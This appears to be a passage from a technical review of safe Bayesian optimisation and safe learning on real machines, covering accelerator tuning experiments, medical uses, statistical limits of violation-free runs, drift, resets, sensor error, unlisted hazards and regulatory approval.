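The largest experiments took place at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, on SwissFEL, a free electron laser that uses a beam of fast electrons to make short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune it, for example when a visiting team needs a different photon energy. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) tuned between 5 and 40 settings, far too many for SafeOpt's grid. Their method searches along one line through the space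 of settings at a time, so it needs only a few hundred candidates per line, however many settings there are.

However, the learner may be unable to go around an unsafe region. If the safe settings form a U shape, with the starting point at one tip and the optimum at the other, the straight line between them passes through unsafe settings. SafeOpt could follow the curve of the U. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this is rarely a severe problem in practice, especially if there are no unsafe settings near the optimum.

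After 600 steps, which took about 15 minutes, the safe version had found a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting while keeping to its constraint. The constraint was a minimum pulse energy, which matters to the scientists using the X-rays. The team had also wanted to limit the loss of electrons from the beam, which can damage the equipment, but the loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons. The test therefore shows that the learner can tune the laser without spoiling users' experiments, but gives little evidence that it can protect the machine. Fiedler and colleagues list this work among the implementations that used heuristic error bounds.

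*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment that dealt directly with machine protection. It was run on the institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator, whose beam carries 1.3 megawatts. Protons that stray from the beam can damage the machine, so a protection system stops the beam if any of many signals crosses its limit. The learner adjusted the magnets that focus the beam early in its path. It tried to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings while keeping 224 signals within their limits.

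The team used several safeguards besides the learner's own certificates:

- They ran the first tests at about a twentieth of the normal beam current, where losses are lower.
- Where a signal had a warning level below the level that stops the beam, they used the warning level as the constraint.
- In the first tests, the learner also had to stay 10% below each constraint.
- Some versions of the learner could change the settings by at most 10% of their range in one step, because the accelerator's feedback systems can't follow abrupt changes.
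- Operators could look at plots of the predicted safe settings and make the model more cautious if these seemed too generous.

The confidence factor was only 1, which put the bound one standard deviation above the predicted value. For a normal distribution, the true value exceeds such a bound 16% of the time, and the bound had to hold for 224 signals. The accelerator therefore relied much more on the other safeguards than on the certificates.

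In the low-current test, the learner tuned five magnets from a deliberately poor starting point. All the safe versions reduced the losses to about the same level without stopping the beam. A version without constraints stopped the beam at step 19, and Nelder-Mead, a standard search method, stopped it at step 12. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, reached the same final level as the safe versions but crossed a warning level on the way. A safe version without the step limit took about one and a half times as long as with it, because the feedback systems needed longer to settle after each large change.

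The learner tuned 16 magnets at full current. These runs used an earlier configuration, without the 10% margin. To save computing time, the team also combined the 224 signals into a single constraint, the highest signal relative to its limit. One version of the learner, which adjusted one magnet at a time, stopped the beam after 110 steps. Another, which first estimated the best direction to change all 16 magnets, completed two runs without a stop. The starting point was already close to the optimum, so the gain was smaller than in the first test, and the team doesn't give it as a percentage.

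They suggest two possible causes for the failure, a noisy signal close to its limit or the combined constraint. That constraint can have a kink wherever a different signal becomes the highest, and a smooth kernel fits kinks badly. The learner could not find out how far it had exceeded the limit, because the protection system stops the beam before the computer records the reading. The failure caused a delay but no damage, because an independent system was ready to intervene.

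The same team also tuned SwissFEL again, this time with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint, and saw no losses. (The text gives the number of settings as 10 and a figure caption gives it as 24.)

### Patients

Nine of the 17 medical studies in the review concern exosuits, exoskeletons or artificial limbs. Eleven of the 17 used basic Bayesian optimisation, and one learned a constraint but allowed violations during tuning. Stenger and colleagues explain that the method suits such devices because it needs few trials, and people have limited time and patience. The absence of safe methods is less worrying if the worst result of a trial is an awkward step and the wearer can ask to stop. It would matter more for a treatment that can cause harm before anyone notices.

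Deep brain stimulation may be closer to that case. Implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain, and somebody has to choose the pulse settings. Fiedler and colleagues cite Sarikhani and colleagues (2021) as an application of SafeOpt and its variants to automated deep brain stimulation. If that work used a heuristic confidence factor, like the other implementations Fiedler and colleagues knew of, its safety rests on clinical precautions and trial results.

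Some of the proofs' assumptions are also harder to justify for a person than for a machine. Fiedler and colleagues give patient comfort as an example of a quantity that must stay above a threshold. LoSBO would need a hard limit on how much a patient's rating of the same sensation varies from one hour to the next. An engineer can find a sensor's largest error in its data sheet, but there is no equivalent source for a patient's ratings.

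People find comparing easier than rating, and two of the medical studies asked which of two settings was better. But a comparison doesn't show whether either setting is acceptable, so a safe learner would also need a direct answer about comfort or harm, as in StageOpt's first stage.

### What a run without violations can rule out

If each trial has the same probability $p$ of a violation and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is approximately

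$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Thirty clean trials are therefore compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%. The table shows the exact limits for the experiments described above.

| Experiment | Trials without a violation | 95% upper limit per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 30 | 9.5% |
| Car steering, one setting | 15 | 18% |
| Car steering, three settings | 13 | 21% |
| X-ray laser | About 600 | 0.5% |

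A team would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to 0.1%. At two minutes per lap, the test car would have to drive for 100 hours, far longer than the manual tuning that the method is supposed to replace.

On the proton accelerator, the version that eventually stopped the beam first ran for about a hundred steps without stopping it. The formula would then have given an upper limit of 3% on the chance of a stop at each step. Even a 1% chance per step would have meant a 67% chance of at least one stop in 110 steps.

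The limits in the table are also too optimistic, because trials within one learning run all rely on the same kernel or Lipschitz constant and so are not independent. Suppose an engineer sets the length-scale too long on one machine in five, which always causes a violation within 30 trials, while the other four machines complete all 30 without one. A clean run then shows only that this machine was probably one of the four, and another 30 trials on it would add almost nothing.

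The learner also chooses each trial based on the earlier ones. Towards the end of the quadrotor run, it was mostly comparing settings close to ones it had already flown safely. Those trials carried little risk, so they are weak evidence about the riskier trials, in which the learner tries settings less like those it has tested. A run of 30 trials may include only a handful of these riskier ones.

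A more careful analysis would count each learning run as a single observation. At 95% confidence, one clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% per run, and two clean runs, as on the proton accelerator, with a rate of up to 78%. A team would need 29 clean runs to bring this upper limit below 10%, each on a different machine with a newly chosen kernel or Lipschitz constant.

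## Problems the proofs leave out: drift, resets, faulty sensors and approval

Even with a correct Lipschitz constant or norm bound, the proofs depend on the machine never changing, every run starting from the same conditions, and the sensors accurately showing whether the machine is safe. Real machines often violate all three assumptions.

### A safe setting can expire

A gas compressor loses efficiency as it wears, and the demand it has to meet varies. SafeOpt can't adapt to these changes because its lower bounds on the safety margins never fall, so a setting it has certified as safe stays certified. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each safety margin changes by at most a known amount per time step. Each lower bound then falls by that amount at every step until a new reading restores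 it.

In the earlier SafeOpt example, a lower bound of 0.5 at setting 0.2 certified every setting up to 0.45. If the margin can fall by 0.02 per trial, the bound drops to 0.3 after ten trials and certifies settings only up to 0.35. After 25 trials it certifies only 0.2. If the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm stops, but a running compressor still needs a controller.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated station with three compressors. Its safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and the total loss of performance was 75% higher. Under the theorem, the safe set should, with high probability, contain no unsafe settings. Some remained, which suggests that the test did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

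A limit on how fast the system can change suits gradual wear better than a sudden fault. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023), the learner compares the score of each flight with its model's prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it discards its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

In one experiment, researchers tuned four gains of a small Crazyflie drone, then abruptly weakened the inner controller that keeps it level. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs after the change, while the new method never crashed. On the real drone, with a larger change, SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs. The new method again had no crashes, but with so few runs this difference could be due to chance.

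The safety proof assumes that the backup controller works before and after every change, and that the gains in use when a change happens keep the drone in the air long enough for the change to be detected. The detector is least sensitive during exploration, because its threshold rises with the model's uncertainty and SafeOpt tends to choose settings the model is uncertain about.

The learner has to discard old data after a change because those readings keep the Gaussian process's error bars narrow around an outdated prediction. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the error bound for the drift in the retained data. With a noise level of 0.1, ten retained episodes and an information gain of 10, the formula multiplies the drift by about 2,000. This makes the bound far too loose for a safety certificate,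 though the paper's aim was performance. In the formula, keeping less data reduces the error from drift but increases the ordinary uncertainty. The learner may therefore never be able to certify as much on a machine that keeps changing as it could on a fixed one.

A learner that adapts to each change may also forget what it learned before. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that repeatedly lost a leg and got it back, among other tasks. Existing methods generally failed to satisfy the safety constraint and retain earlier skills at the same time. The test was fairly lenient, since the constraint applied only on average and the researchers assumed the learner knows when a change occurs.

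### Somebody has to put the machine back

Methods that learn in separate runs need a reset after each one. On hardware, this often means a person picks up the drone or puts the car back at the start. Wendl and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov method described earlier relies on a manual reset at every time step. Some processes can't be reset after a certain point. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give the example of batch chemical reactors, which operators can often reset only before irreversible reactions begin.

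Resets can also be imperfect. Holzapfel and colleagues found that the gains used in one flight affected the next, even after they added a pause between flights.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, avoided most manual resets by giving a low-cost robot arm two tasks that undo each other. One policy puts a cube in a tray and the other takes it out. The first policy worked when they ran it alone but failed five times out of five when the two alternated, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every training demonstration had begun from the same home position. Moving the arm back to that position between attempts, which takes about five seconds, solved the problem. A safety certificate can fail in the same way, because a limit on expected cost from one starting position doesn't cover the others.

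The arm still needed human help. In 51 minutes of robot time, it spent 27% of its working time on failed attempts when it followed a simple rule of always trying whichever task was possible. Under a second rule, it called a person after two failures in a row. Failed attempts then took up 36% of its working time, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it needed twice as many interventions per success. Most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

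In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents restore a robot's workspace automatically after each attempt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a robot with few manual resets may still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections, and recommends recording all such help. The best remedy with a proof is the reset-free method from Prajapat and colleagues, which assumes instead that the learner can steer between any two states of a known safe region. This assumption may hold for a drone, but it does not hold for a reactor whose contents have already reacted.

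### What the sensors miss

A learner's sensors limit how safe it can keep a machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that outdated measurements can cause overshoot, constraint violations and instability even in a system that otherwise performs acceptably.

The cart from the section on safety filters needs 2.29 m to stop from 4 m/s in the worst case. Suppose its latest reading is 0.2 seconds old and it has been accelerating at 2 m/s² since then. With the worst disturbance, it has travelled another 0.87 m and reached 4.7 m/s, so it now needs 3.16 m to stop. The filter must start braking when the delayed reading shows 4.03 m to the wall. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields for learners that receive every observation a fixed number of steps late. These shields have to allow for everything that could have happened since the latest observation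 they received.

Bias is harder to notice than delay. If a rangefinder always adds half a metre, repeated readings agree but are all wrong. The Gaussian process bounds rely on errors averaging zero, so more readings only make the learner more confident in the wrong value. A hard limit on sensor error, as in LoSBO, can cover a bias if bias and noise together stay within the limit.

Barrier functions can include a similar allowance. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, developed a version for imperfect measurements and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. For the cart, if the distance could be wrong by 0.3 m and the speed by 0.2 m/s, the filter would need $0.3 + 4.2^2/7 = 2.82$ m. *Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation* (2024) extends the idea to rough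 models, again with known upper limits on the errors. The error from a camera blinded by the sun may exceed any such limit, so the cart also needs a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

The sensor may also be accurate but in the wrong place. A thermometer in a data centre can read a safe 24°C while a server with a blocked fan overheats. This violates full observability, which Fisac and colleagues assume and which requires the controller to always know the complete state. The remedy is to measure the server's temperature directly, or to find out by experiment how far it can differ from the thermometer's reading.

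### Hazards nobody wrote down

The proofs also cover only the hazards the designer lists. In Fisac and colleagues' framework, the designer specifies every unacceptable state in advance, and the list never changes. In their drone tests, the constraints were the floor and the ceiling. A filter with only those two limits would let the drone fly into a person without violating the theorem's guarantee.

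In one session with Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm, two attempts began while a person was still moving the cube by hand. The system recorded time, joint movement and calls for help, but its cost function had no term for touching a hand. This matters little with a small desktop arm, but an industrial arm could injure someone.

More data can't fix this, because the learner isn't measuring the missing hazard. A careful hazard review will find some omissions, but every added constraint needs its own sensor and certificate. The best protection therefore doesn't depend on a list of hazards. Fisac and colleagues mention earlier experiments that used a pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a car and a net around a drone. They criticise these measures as ad hoc and note that handing control to a pilot often leads to accidents. That criticism is fair, but a net catches a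 drone whatever made it fall, and physical limits on speed, force and energy have the same advantage.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

A setting that has run on a machine for years is a well-supported starting point, at least under the same conditions. A policy from a simulator needs more justification. Wendl and colleagues assume that the simulator's error is within a known limit for every state and action. If the real error is larger, as when the cart's floor was more slippery than its filter assumed, the guarantee does not hold even before the learner has collected any data.

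Vignola and colleagues express the simulator's error as a norm bound $B$. They accept prior knowledge from any source, including past data, if someone can give a meaningful bound on its error. If the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, the initial model allows each predicted coordinate to be wrong by up to $B$ at every step. For a position in metres and ten steps per second, even $B = 0.05$ allows half a metre of error to build up in a second. A smaller $B$ may understate the simulator's error, but a larger one may leave no policy that is certain to be safe.

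Engineers can compare the simulator with data from the real machine, but only where the existing controller has taken it.

One cautious remedy is to begin with very short runs. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that if a system always starts in a safe state, every control sequence is safe at time zero, which is enough to form their initial safe set. The learner can then lengthen the runs as its bounds allow. This works for a tank that heats slowly and that an operator can cool again. It is less useful for a drone, which would still be in mid-air at the end of a half-second run.

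### Learning before and after approval

Most hardware experiments on safe exploration have resembled supervised commissioning. Engineers let the learner tune a machine for minutes or hours, watch the results and keep the best settings. If they then freeze the settings, an authority can test the finished controller like any other. If the learner keeps learning in service, it changes the controller after approval, perhaps with nobody watching and with members of the public nearby.

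The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its 2024 machine-learning guidance for models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval. The guidance does not cover models that keep learning in service. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating context, and calls for assurance throughout their life cycle.

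Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was working toward this.

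The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, does not require freezing. The manufacturer must fix the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. An outside body must assess any component that performs a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learner that tunes gains behind a filter with fixed limits seems to fit these rules. SafeOpt is a harder case because it keeps the machine safe by restricting it to a range of permitted settings, and it enlarges that range as it learns.

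US medical device law allows a manufacturer to get changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended change, the method for testing and installing it, and its risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance of December 2024 covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people review. In principle, a brain stimulator could therefore adjust its own pulses if the agency had already accepted the range and the test procedure. A plan to let the device keep learning, without those details, would be too vague.

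A theorem can support an application under any of these systems, but only as one step in the argument. It shows that the learner stays within its limits if certain conditions hold. The manufacturer then has to provide evidence that each condition holds, such as calibration records showing that sensor error stays within the assumed bound.

Freezing a controller simplifies approval but doesn't stop the machine from changing. In Holzapfel and colleagues' hardware test, a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring and settled on its best gains also crashed in 2 of 10 runs after the change. A frozen controller therefore needs monitoring and periodic retesting.

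### What a conditional proof is worth

Sceptics argue that a proof adds little if nobody can check its conditions. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that every model-based guarantee depends on the model being valid, and that cautious assumptions restrict the learner while optimistic ones may be false. A theorem can also create false confidence if readers remember the 99% figure without its conditions.

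Proofs are useful because they make the conditions for safety explicit. An engineer who has only seen a controller work doesn't know which change would make it dangerous. A proof gives the engineer a list of assumptions to test and monitor. Fisac and colleagues, for example, had their drone compare measured disturbances with the assumed limit.

Both arguments have merit, because some conditions are much easier to check than others.

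| Condition | Evidence before learning | Check during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error stays within its limit | Calibration against a better instrument | Compare two different sensors |
| The machine changes slowly enough | Maintenance and test records | Repeat a reference trial |
| Every run starts from similar conditions | Measurements after trial resets | Block the run if the start is out of range |
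| The simulator's error is within its limit | Comparison with runs of the existing controller | Stop if a prediction misses by more than the limit |
| The RKHS norm is below its bound | No direct test | Stop if the readings require a larger norm |
| The list of hazards is complete | Independent hazard review | Investigate near misses |

A proof gives engineers something definite to measure for the first four conditions. The sceptics are largely right about the RKHS norm, because readings can show that a bound on it is too low but never that it is high enough. Measurements also can't show that the list of hazards is complete, but that would be true even without a proof.

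Checks during learning, like a backup controller, help only if the warning comes before the damage. A worn compressor may lose its safety margin over weeks, which leaves time to repeat a reference trial. A learner that chooses drug doses may get no warning, so it needs evidence for every condition before the first dose.
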